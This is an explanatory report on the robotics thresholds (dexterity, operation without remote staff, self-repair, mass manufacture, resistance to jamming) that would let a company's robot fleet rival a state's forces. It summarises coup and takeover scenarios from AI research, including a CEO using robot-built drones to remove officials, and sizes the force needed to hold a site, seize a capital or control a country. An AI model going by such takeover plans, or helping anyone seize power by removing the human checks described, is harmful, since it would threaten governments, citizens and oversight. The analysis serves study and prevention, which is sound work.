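# Robotics thresholds that would let corporate robot fleets rival state force

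## What it would mean for a company's robots to rival a state's forces

State force is the police, paramilitary and military units that a government can use to compel obedience on its territory. Companies employ guards, and a few have hired mercenaries, but no company today could expect to win an armed fight with the government of a major country. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and political power now ask whether robots could change that. Companies are building robots in growing numbers, and a company that builds a robot usually also writes its software. A corporate fleet here means the robots, drones or driverless vehicles that one company owns or can command through its software, including units it has sold.

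Corporate robot fleets come in several forms, and most of the machines do civilian work. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, usually with two arms and two legs, although some makers also count wheeled or child-sized models. They are attractive for any job, including guarding, because they could in principle use the doors, stairs, vehicles and tools designed for people. Four-legged robots, many of them the size of a large dog, carry cameras and sensors over stairs and rough ground, often for industrial inspection. Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board. Small ones are cheap and fast, but they can typically fly for less than an hour on a battery. Driverless cars already work as taxis in several cities. They could carry loads or block a road, but they are useless inside a building.

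Companies also differ in how much control they have over their robots. An operator of driverless taxis normally keeps its cars and runs them centrally, but a drone maker sells most of its aircraft and could then control them only through a software update, which the buyer may never install. Counting every unit a company has sold would therefore overstate the force it could use.

### Why people have been the limit

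Private armies have so far needed human soldiers, who can refuse an order, change sides or tell the authorities what their employer is planning. The British East India Company, the best-known firm with its own army, ruled much of India in the early nineteenth century with roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indians who served for pay. When a large part of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the company needed the Crown's troops to restore its rule, and Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown the following year.

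*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that robots could end rulers' old dependence on other people. The report was published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the strategic consequences of AI. Even dictators rely on soldiers for military power, officials for administrative power and a workforce for economic power, and any of these people can withhold their help. In mature democracies this check is so strong that armies rarely even attempt a coup. Soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter has nobody to count on. A robot that fully replaces a soldier removes the check, because whoever controls its instructions doesn't have to persuade anyone.

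The authors expect pressure to make military systems follow the law and do not claim that robots will obey one person by default, but they worry that this pressure could fail. Leaders have their own reasons to want obedience. It is hard to write rules in advance for a constitutional crisis in which two authorities disagree about what is legal. During a war, militaries could rush machines into service before testing them properly. There may be even less resistance inside a private company because, as Forethought points out, a chief executive may find it easy to demand that the company's systems answer only to him.

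Most of the report's military routes to a coup depend on robots that the state's own army has deployed, for instance through hacking or a hidden loyalty. A corporate fleet could instead take the route the report calls a "rapid, secret build-out" of military force, which doesn't require the army to deploy robots. Building an army today takes many people a long time, so a government would notice and stop the attempt long before the army was dangerous. Advanced AI could compress years of weapons research into months, and once machines do the physical work too, a firm could design and manufacture weapons with no human employee in a position to inform on it.

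The report illustrates this with a short story about an AI company that automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work, and replaces all its employees. It takes in trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" important officials. Thousands of drones patrol the capital while he declares himself acting head of state.

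In the story, the general-purpose robots build the small drones that do the fighting, so a fleet of humanoids could matter a great deal even if none of them carried a weapon. The company hides only its decision to use its factories to make weapons, since nobody could hide a company with trillions of dollars and that many factories. The paper seems to acknowledge this by recommending oversight of any drone or robot factory that its owner could convert quickly and discreetly, whatever its intended use. That focus is sensible, but the story also requires a government to have had years of warning about the industrial base and to have let it grow.

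The whole argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 the authors described such AI as much more advanced than what existed at the time.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto sort the ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all people. One is a "global civil war" between robotics companies and governments. In this scenario, privately owned robot fleets become self-sufficient, mining and manufacturing enough to produce more robots that do the same. Governments feel threatened. Authoritarian countries in effect nationalise the industry, but elsewhere legislatures split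 along party lines and pass nothing.

In this scenario, the violence begins when spy drones from an authoritarian country approach a robotics company's facilities. The company destroys them and then, without permission, attacks drone facilities abroad. Its own government sends law enforcement, and the executives, afraid for their lives and freedom, launch a covert cyberattack on that government. The government traces the attack and responds with military force. Companies elsewhere take this as a precedent, and armed conflicts break out between many firms and their governments. One company eventually releases a lethal pathogen from drones, planning to use its privately held vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

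Robots make the companies confident and independent enough to start this war, but a biological weapon, rather than the robots, wins it. Critch and Tsimerman also differ from Forethought about the role of people. Their companies still have staff, who come to see their employer as their protector and grow more loyal to it than to their country, while colleagues who disagree resign. If that is plausible, a company need not replace everyone who might refuse, because those people could leave on their own. Robots would still matter, since a small, loyal staff can fight a state only if machines make up for its lack of numbers.

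Both texts describe hypothetical scenarios. Neither reports a test or a historical case in which a company's machines defeated a government, and Critch and Tsimerman present their futures as possibilities that people can work to avoid. The scenarios are useful for identifying what a company would need to rival a state's forces, but they don't show how likely a company is to get it.

### Three levels of rivalry

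A company's robots could rival a state's forces by holding a single factory or data centre against the police, seizing a capital city, or controlling a country. Each would require a very different number of robots.

Holding a site means that police alone can no longer enforce a court order there. As a rough yardstick, *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), by James Quinlivan of the research organisation RAND, put the United States at about 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 residents. At that ratio, a county of 200,000 people has about 460 officers, spread across all shifts and duties. A few hundred robots that could block entrances and resist removal might plausibly hold out against them. At this level, though, the company rivals the state only until the government escalates. The government can call in other forces and then soldiers, cut off electricity, freeze bank accounts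 and arrest the managers at home, and the robots would be much less likely to hold out against those measures.

Seizing a capital takes more, but the force can still be small. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has 500 to 1,000 soldiers, so this implies perhaps 1,500 to 3,000. Davidson explained how so few can be enough in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts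 them, each unit concludes that the others have joined the coup. Davidson suggested that a tenth of an army could succeed in this way, even if most of the rest preferred the old government. He granted that the minority would be outgunned if the majority knew they were all on the same side.

This logic applies poorly to a company. Soldiers may believe a general who claims the army's support, and they hesitate to fire on other soldiers. A chief executive has no such standing with the troops, who also have far less reason to spare machines. A robot fleet from outside the army would probably unite the army against it, and Davidson's minority loses when that happens. The few battalions are therefore best treated as a lower bound, and a company would probably need far more unless it could also paralyse the chain of command, as the drones in Forethought's story do by removing officials.

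Keeping a capital is harder than taking it. Quinlivan warned that an intervening force loses its credibility unless it quickly controls the capital and establishes visible order there. He also calculated that a force of ten per 1,000 residents, or 10,000 people in a mid-sized city of one million, could require about a quarter of the U.S. Army's regular infantry battalions as they stood in 1995.

The usual yardstick for controlling a whole country is about 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents. It comes largely from the cases in Quinlivan's article on stability operations, in which soldiers and police together try to restore enough order for ordinary life to go on. He argued that the size of the force needed depends on the population, not the number of guerrillas, because most of the work is protecting and controlling people where they live. In Malaya in 1952, the British and local authorities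 had more than 111,000 full-time soldiers and police for 5.5 million inhabitants. In Northern Ireland, the British government kept about 32,000 for more than 25 years, for a population of 1.6 million. Both ratios are roughly 20 per 1,000.

Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and set no minimum. A field manual of the U.S. Army and the Marine Corps states that 20 troops per 1,000 residents "is often considered the minimum troop density required", though it warns against relying on any fixed ratio. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a later study of 42 insurgencies by the U.S. Army's Center for Army Analysis, which put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence increases. Other analysts reject measuring troops against population. The Dupuy Institute had earlier analysed 83 cases and found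 that outcomes followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents; above ten to one, the government nearly always won. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, recent studies generally agree that more manpower goes with better results, but not on how much is enough.

The gap between 2.8 and 20 is enormous once it meets real populations.

| Population | Force at 2.8 per 1,000 | Force at 20 per 1,000 |
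|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 14,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 million | 140,000 | 1 million |
| 340 million (about that of the United States) | 950,000 | 6.8 million |

Where a company would fall between the columns depends mostly on whether people obey it. Two of Quinlivan's cases had the same force density, about 2.2 personnel per 1,000 people, but different results. In occupied Germany, after the surrender, an American constabulary of that size was entirely adequate for policing. In Cambodia, a United Nations force had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing the armed factions. A company that had just overthrown an elected government could hardly count on the obedience seen in Germany. Ruthlessness might not greatly reduce the number of robots it needed, either. India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, which human rights groups accused of hundreds of disappearances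 and summary executions, still used about 115,000 personnel for 20.2 million people, or 5.7 per 1,000.

These ratios also assume that no regular army is fighting the force that controls the population. A company would first have to defeat the state's army or make it stand aside, and a ratio of personnel to residents doesn't measure what that would take. The ratios give only the order of magnitude of the fleet needed for control, because one robot is not equivalent to one soldier. A robot that needs neither sleep nor leave might do the work of several sentries, but it might be worse than a person at talking to people and judging what they say, which is much of policing.

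### The five thresholds

A threshold is a measurable level of capability beyond which a fleet can do something new that matters for the use of force. Five capabilities come up most often as preconditions for a corporate fleet to rival state force, and most of them would let the company do without a group of people it still depends on.

- **Dexterity:** a robot handles unfamiliar objects in places it has never seen about as reliably and as fast as an ordinary adult, so that people no longer have to do the difficult manual work.
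- **Operation without remote operators:** the fleet keeps working with no teleoperation, which is direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance, and with so little remote assistance, or occasional help from a distant person, that a walkout by the support staff would not stop it.
- **Self-charging and self-repair:** the robots recharge, diagnose and mend one another well enough to keep the fleet's availability, the share that is charged, undamaged and ready to work, high for weeks without human technicians.
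- **Mass manufacture:** a company produces enough robots to reach the numbers for a site, a capital or a country, and replaces losses at least as fast as they occur.
- **Operation under jamming:** the robots carry on with their task when an opponent drowns their radio signals in noise (jamming) or replaces them with false ones (spoofing).

Thresholds need to be measurable so that people can agree on whether robots have met them. If a company films a robot folding a shirt and claims "human-level dexterity", a sceptic can watch the same film and disagree. They can settle the matter only if they have agreed beforehand on the tasks, the setting, the success rate and the amount of human help. Similarly, two experts who forecast different years for "autonomous" robots may disagree about the future, or they may only mean different things by the word. A regulator who wants to act before a threshold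 is crossed also needs a number an inspector can check, such as how many hours a fleet ran without a technician, because an inspector cannot check whether a fleet is self-sufficient in some general sense.

The share of robots available for duty strongly affects how many a company must own. Suppose a company needed 100,000 robots on duty in a country of five million people, which would match the ratio of soldiers and police to population in Malaya if one robot replaced each of them. With 90 per cent availability, the company would have to own about 111,000 robots. At 50 per cent, it would need 200,000, along with the chargers, spare parts and repair benches to support them.

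## Dexterity in unfamiliar places

Factory robots have welded car bodies for decades, but each one repeats a programmed movement on a part that always arrives in the same position. A robot that enters an unfamiliar building may encounter doors with knobs or levers, drawers that stick, and furniture of a kind it has never handled. Engineers cannot write a separate program for every handle and drawer, so they now build robots that learn from examples.

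### How a robot learns to handle objects

The usual method starts with imitation. A person teleoperates the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported that Physical Intelligence, an American robot-software startup, used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in which software controls a simulated household robot, gave entrants 1,950 hours of recordings, made up of 200 recordings for each of 100 tasks.

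Demonstrations are slow to collect because somebody has to run a robot or a detailed simulation of one, whereas language models learn from billions of pages of text that already exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, describes the shortage of robot data as the biggest constraint on robot learning.

The recordings also don't show how to recover from a mistake, which a robot badly needs to know in an unfamiliar place. Robot Learning Collective, the team that won the contest in 2025, notes in *winning behavior 1k challenge* that the training set contained only successful demonstrations. A robot that misses a handle or knocks over a cup is in a situation that none of its examples covers. The operator's controls can narrow the data further. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the contest's control device could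 bend the simulated robot's torso only along one fixed path, with an adjustable tilt, so no recording shows it bending any other way.

Engineers use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. They usually start with a network that has already learned from text and pictures what a teapot is and why someone might fill it, so the demonstrations mainly have to teach the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson called it "wild" that this works.

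Both top teams in the 2025 contest built on Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which combines a large network that interprets the images with a smaller one that generates the movements. The smaller network learns to generate movements by removing noise. During training, a program blends a real movement *a* from a demonstration with random noise *ε* to produce *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*, where *t* is the share of noise. The network receives this blend together with the camera images and estimates *ε* − *a*, the direction from the real movement to the noise. To control a robot, the network starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, step by step, until it reaches a plausible movement. In Larchenko and colleagues' version, each movement is a sequence of 30 commands, or about one second of motion.

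Such a network struggles when two moments look alike. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot puts the food away, so a network that receives only the current image may repeat a finished step or skip one. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the next frames of video along with the robot's movements. It receives images from the previous two seconds and a running estimate of its progress through the task. Physical Intelligence's latest model can retain up to 15 minutes of observations by compressing them into text, according to Understanding AI, but many ordinary jobs take hours.

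A robot trained only by imitation learns just what its operators happened to do. Reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own attempts. The robot tries a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and further training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. This can work well for a single precise skill. Rivière and Denain reported in *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) that ByteDance's GR-RL threads shoelaces through eyelets in 83 per cent of attempts, though about five times more slowly than a person and with no evidence that it can lace other shoes.

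After each attempt, somebody has to judge whether the robot succeeded and put everything back, and some damage, such as a broken egg, cannot be undone. Researchers therefore do much of this work in simulation, where a program can restore the scene in seconds. Larchenko and colleagues restored failed simulated attempts, had a person teleoperate the robot out of trouble, and added these corrections to the training data. On one task, setting up a coffee station, the average score was 0.367 with the corrections and 0.267 without them, where 1 is complete success. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team lacked the time and computing power to repeat the exercise for 100 tasks.

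In the last step, each command from the network sets target positions for the joints, motors drive the joints towards them, and the cameras supply new images for the next command. Small errors matter much more when handling objects than when walking or driving. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Many robots have a simple gripper with two fingers and no sense of touch, so the software has to infer from images whether a grip is firm. Physical Intelligence puts a camera on the wrist, close enough to show the rubber fingers and the object bending under pressure. Touch sensors would measure the force directly, but Holson describes them as more expensive, more delicate and far less developed than cameras.

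### What would count as crossing the threshold

An ordinary adult can walk into an unfamiliar building and open its doors, empty its cupboards and carry out its furniture. Whether a robot can do the same depends on four things: the range of tasks it can do with the same software, the share of them it finishes without help, its speed compared with a person's, and how well it can do a learned task in places and with objects that were not in its training, which is called transfer.

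A strict test might use 100 tasks chosen by an outside examiner, in buildings the maker has never seen. The robot would have to finish 95 per cent of them, in no more than twice the time an adult takes, with no new demonstrations. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but it is more important that one robot meet all four standards in the same test, because a company can easily do well on one measure by giving up another. For example, it could make a robot very reliable by limiting it to folding napkins, or have it attempt a wide range of tasks and fail half of them.

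The success rate is harder to reach than it sounds because errors compound. If a robot completes each of a task's *n* steps with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Failures if 1,000 robots each attempt the task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | about 920 |
| 99% | 61% | about 395 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 50 |

To go from 61 to 95 per cent, the robot has to make a tenth as many mistakes on each step. The formula assumes that each step fails independently and that one failure ruins the task. It doesn't apply to people, because they notice when they have dropped something and pick it up again. If a robot with 99 per cent success per step could repair half its mistakes, it would finish the 50-step task 78 per cent of the time. The lack of examples of recovery in the training data is therefore a serious handicap, particularly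 for long tasks.

### What real robots could do

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain published the broadest assessment of real robots through Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For each of 14 tasks, they looked for the best available robot of any shape and graded the evidence on a scale from early research to commercial use.

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; moving underwater |
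| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Picking is the only object-handling task that has reached production. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks goods as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people, can barely leave its spot and requests human help when it fails. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers once an employee has moved it into position. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such warehouse robots are more than 99 per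 cent reliable, and possibly 99.9. These machines would pass the threshold's tests of success and speed, but each does one kind of job in a place designed for it.

Robots fold laundry less reliably as the items become more varied. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, at about 60 per cent of human speed, and succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence reported success rates of 95 per cent for T-shirts and shorts and 75 per cent for jeans, which took at least ten times as long as a person needs. The company also has some of the best evidence that robots can use their skills in unfamiliar places. Its robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and a model trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms in other homes, though it often failed on the first try.

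Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they considered transfer to new tasks and settings the main obstacle. Most demonstrations used a robot that its makers had trained for that task in that setting. Much of the evidence comes from companies, which choose the videos they release, so the grades could be too generous for tasks that nobody outside the company has checked.

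Holson's challenges show that robots are improving fast, but also that completing a task can prove little about a robot's ability. In September 2025 he published 15 everyday tasks, which he called the Humanoid Olympics. Three involved opening doors, and others included making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and peeling an orange. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. In about three and a half months, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them according to Scientific American, or 10 according to Understanding AI. But the company trained its robot separately for each task. The robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, and it took four to ten times longer than a person on almost all the tasks.

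Holson released a harder set in January 2026, with tasks such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Two startups now say their models can do a new task after one human demonstration. Generalist said this of its newest model in August 2026, and Skild AI soon said it of its model S1, for tasks of up to ten minutes. So far, only the companies have reported these results. If outsiders confirm them, the many hours of demonstrations that each new task now takes would become much less of a barrier.

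### Household tasks in simulation

The most widely quoted figure on household robots comes from the AI Index, which states in its chapter highlights that robots succeed in only 12 per cent of "real household tasks". That result is from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which took place entirely in a simulator. The tasks are real in the sense that they came from surveys of what people want robots to do. The winning team completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts and, counting partly completed tasks, satisfied about 26 per cent of the goals.

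The AI Index contrasts this with 89.4 per cent on RLBench, an older benchmark for robot arms, and treats the gap as one between predictable labs and unpredictable homes. But both benchmarks are simulations. RLBench tasks are short, such as stacking a few objects, whereas an average BEHAVIOR task took a human operator more than six minutes in 2025 and required the robot to move between rooms. The gap therefore reflects the length and complexity of the tasks more than the conditions in real homes, where robots might do worse still.

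The 12 per cent figure is also out of date. In the 2026 contest, He and colleagues came second and completed 41.2 per cent of attempts on the official private test. The contest had grown from 50 tasks to 100 and from three simulated homes to seven, and the time limit had fallen from twice the average human operator's time to one and a half times.

The new tasks may have been slightly easier, but the difference is much too small to explain a success rate more than three times as high. Published averages imply that operators needed about 306 seconds for a new task and 397 for an old one. Larchenko and colleagues' learned model had a partial-credit score of about 0.41 on the new tasks and 0.37 on the old. On the 50 old tasks, the same team's score rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year despite the tighter time limit, so much of the progress appears to be real.

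Even the best robots in the contest were unreliable. Larchenko and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 413 stages, or about four per task. If the stages failed independently, a 41 per cent success rate on whole tasks would mean about 80 per cent on each stage. Results also vary greatly between tasks. In the self-reported results of *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts but failed every attempt to clean a patio.

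The contest only partly tests transfer. The objects are in new positions, but every team can train on 200 demonstrations of each task it will face. A company's robot in an unfamiliar building would have no demonstrations of the tasks it had to do there.

### General AI models as controllers

Some researchers have begun to use general AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to control robots directly. These models have broad knowledge of objects and can plan long tasks, but most have little or no training in movement.

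In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested several models, mostly in simulation. When the models had to steer a robot arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. None could make a collapsed humanoid stand up. Speed was part of the problem, because a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models could produce fewer than one. The researchers paused the simulator between commands, so the results were better than the models could have achieved in real time.

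A tool that measured the distance to any point in the camera image raised the best model's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent on a set of ten tasks. The general models also did better when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot directly, although on familiar tasks the pair did worse than the vision-language-action model alone. With help from the strongest general models, the vision-language-action model sometimes succeeded at three new tasks that it could not do alone.

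Newer models can do more. Larchenko et al. used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, for 14 BEHAVIOR tasks that their own learned model did poorly on. Astra first practised on training layouts, compared its failures with human demonstrations and wrote instructions for itself, without any change to its network. It then controlled the robot through short programs that measured positions and set goals for the gripper. It scored 0.639 on average, against 0.108 for the learned model. The team chose these tasks partly because Astra had done well on them in trials, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection. According to He et al., another team tried Astra once on each of the 100 tasks and reported a 37 per cent success rate.

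Knowing the exact positions of objects seems to have mattered as much as the model. Larchenko and colleagues first estimated positions from the images, and the gripper missed objects by centimetres. They then used the simulator's depth images, whose worst error was about a thousandth of a millimetre. No real camera on a moving robot is nearly that accurate, so the success would be hard to reproduce in an actual kitchen. The robot was also slow, with a typical attempt taking 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the robot's movements alone, and costing tens of dollars. Nothing in the simulation moved while Astra worked out what to do next, but in a real building people could move and doors could close during that time.

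Anthropic's few trials with a real four-legged robot suggest how large this gap may be. No model completed a lap of an office corridor using only the robot's camera. One model steered the robot into a small trash can, which it then dragged for a couple of metres. These models were older than Astra and the trials were informal, but the mistakes were about the robot's location, which a robot needs to track in any unfamiliar building.

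### Are hands or software the limit?

Roboticists disagree about why robots remain clumsy. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, has argued that humanoids will not learn human dexterity from video, because video doesn't record what a hand feels. People constantly adjust their grip by touch, often without looking. If Brooks is right, more of today's kind of demonstrations won't be enough, and robots will need hands with many touch sensors, which make the hands harder to mass-produce.

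Holson initially held a similar belief, and chose several of his challenges because he thought they required a sense of force. He was surprised when Physical Intelligence completed them with cameras and simple grippers. But a camera can show a knife pressing into bread, not a hand inside a pocket. When asked how a robot could find keys there without touch, Holson said nobody knows yet.

Teleoperation can separate the two explanations. If a person can do a task with the robot's body but the software can't, the software is at fault. People recorded all 20,000 BEHAVIOR demonstrations with a simulated robot that has two-fingered grippers, so its body is good enough for all 100 tasks, but the second-placed team failed at most of its attempts. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) shows how much better software can improve results with the same body. On five of the tasks, π0.5 alone succeeded in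 7 of 100 attempts, while a system that added planning and supervision succeeded in 37. However, the organisers presumably chose tasks that this body could do, so the comparison cannot show that grippers are enough for every task.

Generalisation is a central difficulty, according to Understanding AI. Companies can teach a robot almost any single task with enough effort, but factories have already automated most of the tasks that justify such effort. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a Galbot robot needed about 40 seconds to move each box, and its makers had to train it for five minutes on every new product. Generalist's chief executive thinks his company has basically solved the problem of changing backgrounds, but a robot that has learned to pack a backpack with a zip might still fail with one that has buckles. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times more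 data.

For most tasks tested so far, the evidence points to software as the main limit. This makes the threshold harder for outsiders to monitor, because a company can improve the dexterity of robots it has already sold by sending them an update, whereas new hands would have to be manufactured. Touch sensing may still become the limit for work that a camera can't see.

### What force requires of hands

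None of Epoch AI's tasks, Holson's challenges or the BEHAVIOR tasks involves a person who resists, so their results are only indirect evidence of how useful robots would be for police or military work. Some parts of that work are much closer than others.

Robots are fairly close to being able to open ordinary doors. Several research robots have done it, and Physical Intelligence's robot has unlocked a door with a key, although it took about five times as long as a person would and has apparently only done so with a lock it had trained on. Robots already routinely carry loads across flat floors, and Amazon's wheeled Proteus can move up to 400 kilograms. Humanoids are much weaker. Until recently, the Unitree G1, one of the most common models, could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for half an hour or more. Unitree has since improved it, but it must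 still stop for about ten minutes after five to 15 minutes of work.

Searching a house would require a robot to open unfamiliar drawers, move what is inside and recognise what matters. Tidying a bedroom is the nearest equivalent, and robots do it slowly and often fail on the first try. Searching a person is harder still, because hands have to feel what clothing hides. Repair requires handling tools, screws and flexible cables in cramped spaces. The battery maker CATL claims its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs with 99 per cent reliability at human speed, but Rivière and Denain classed general furniture assembly as early research.

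Detaining someone is probably the furthest off. A household robot can take ten times as long as a person to fold a shirt and still be useful, but a robot that slow could not hold a struggling suspect. In August 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, so robots may soon be able to catch people but not handcuff them. They could also hurt people badly, because most legged robots fall when they lose power. Agility Robotics still keeps its humanoids in enclosures away from workers. A company that did not care about injuries could use armed threats instead of restraint, which would make dexterity less important but give the government a stronger reason to send soldiers.

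A fleet can do a lot without hands. Wheeled robots can block an entrance or bring supplies, and they run for 10 to 20 hours on a charge, though they struggle on stairs and rough ground. The best four-legged robots can patrol such places for about two hours. Drones can watch a perimeter, and some can already fly by themselves through mines and boilers without satellite navigation. Armed drones can kill, and the coup in Forethought's story depends on them. These machines might help a company hold a site or attack officials long before its robots could handle objects in unfamiliar homes. They are much less useful for controlling a population, because somebody still has to enter homes, search them and take people away. Until robots can do that, the company would need human staff, who could refuse.

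## Operating without remote human operators

A robot fleet depends partly on staff who operate or assist the robots remotely. If they stop work, the fleet may stop too, however dexterous the robots are.

### Who decides at each level of autonomy

Companies can reduce human involvement in steps, from direct control to no help at all.

| Level | Who controls the movements | Who makes the difficult decisions |
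|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person | The same person |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot's software, until a person takes over | The software, but a person watches and can overrule it |
| Remote assistance | The robot's software | A person, when the software requests help |
| No human help | The robot's software | The software, within goals that people have set |

Teleoperation requires one operator for every working robot. Supervised autonomy requires fewer, but each supervisor has to notice when the software is making a mistake and so can watch only a few robots at once. According to Human Progress, a website about long-run improvements in living standards, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since loosened the rule.

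In remote assistance, a person answers a request from a robot's software and then moves on to another robot, so nobody watches continuously. Companies' letters to Edward Markey, a U.S. senator who investigated the practice in 2026, show that they give these assistants different powers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can offer only information or advice. Assistants at the shuttle company May Mobility can also approve driving choices outside the vehicle's usual limits. Tesla lets its operators drive a stuck robotaxi themselves as a last resort.

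At the last level, the software has to solve every problem itself or leave the task unfinished. People still choose the fleet's goals, but no operator has to help carry them out.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) notes that robotaxi companies call all kinds of remote access "teleoperation", even when the remote worker only answers questions. A company can also truthfully deny that anyone drives its vehicles remotely while dozens of people help those vehicles.

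Companies also insist that the software makes the final decision. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, told a Senate hearing that the car asks for guidance but "is always in charge" of the driving. However, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The car requests help when its software is unsure, which is also when the software is least able to recognise a bad answer, so an assistant can determine what the car does without controlling the steering.

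### How many people have to agree

A simple formula gives the number of operators a fleet needs:

operators on shift = robots × share of operating time needing a person ÷ share of the shift an operator is busy

Suppose 100,000 robots are working and each operator is busy 80 per cent of the time. Operators need some slack because requests arrive unevenly, and robots would otherwise have to wait. If the robots need a person for 5 per cent of their operating time, an average of 5,000 need help at once, and the company needs 5,000 ÷ 0.8 = 6,250 operators on shift. At 0.05 per cent, an average of 50 robots need help at once, and about 63 operators are enough.

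Aurora needs four assistants to keep one seat occupied around the clock, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, so each covers an average of 42 of the week's 168 hours.

| Share of time needing a person | Time per robot per day, if it works around the clock | Operators on shift | Operators employed |
|---|---|---|---|
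| 100% | 24 hours | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| 5% | 72 minutes | 6,250 | 25,000 |
| 0.5% | 7 minutes | 625 | 2,500 |
| 0.05% | 43 seconds | 63 | 250 |

These numbers matter politically because they measure how many people must consent to what the fleet does. Operators can refuse to help a robot that is blocking the police, go on strike, or tell the authorities what they have seen through the robots' cameras. A company could hardly keep an illegal plan secret among 25,000 operators, but it might find 250 who are loyal to the chief executive or whom it can pay to keep quiet.

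A small team of operators can still be a powerful check on the company. If the robots stop without the team's help, 250 operators can disable all 100,000 by walking out together, and the police need to find only a few control rooms to stop the fleet. The company could hire operators abroad, who might care less about the government its robots were defying and would be harder for that government to arrest, but it would then depend on an international connection and the other country's goodwill. Loyal operators are easier to find when fewer are needed, but the company remains vulnerable to a walkout until its robots can keep working when no operator responds.

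An inspector could test this by closing the remote assistance centre for a week that includes some disruption, such as a power cut, and measuring how much of its normal work the fleet completes. A reasonable standard might be 95 per cent, with nobody on site stepping in for the missing operators. Aurora says that a truck that gets no answer from remote assistance will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. That is sensible for a truck, but a robot guarding a gate would leave it unguarded if it did the same, so stopping safely would not count as success.

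### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ground robots have seen more combat in Ukraine than anywhere else, and people still steer most of them. Ukrainian units use small wheeled and tracked machines mainly to take supplies to the front and bring back the wounded, because drones have made these journeys so dangerous for soldiers. Other robots lay mines, carry explosives to enemy positions or have a mounted machine gun. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply up to 15,000 ground robots in 2025. The number in working order at any moment would be much smaller, since units lose many.

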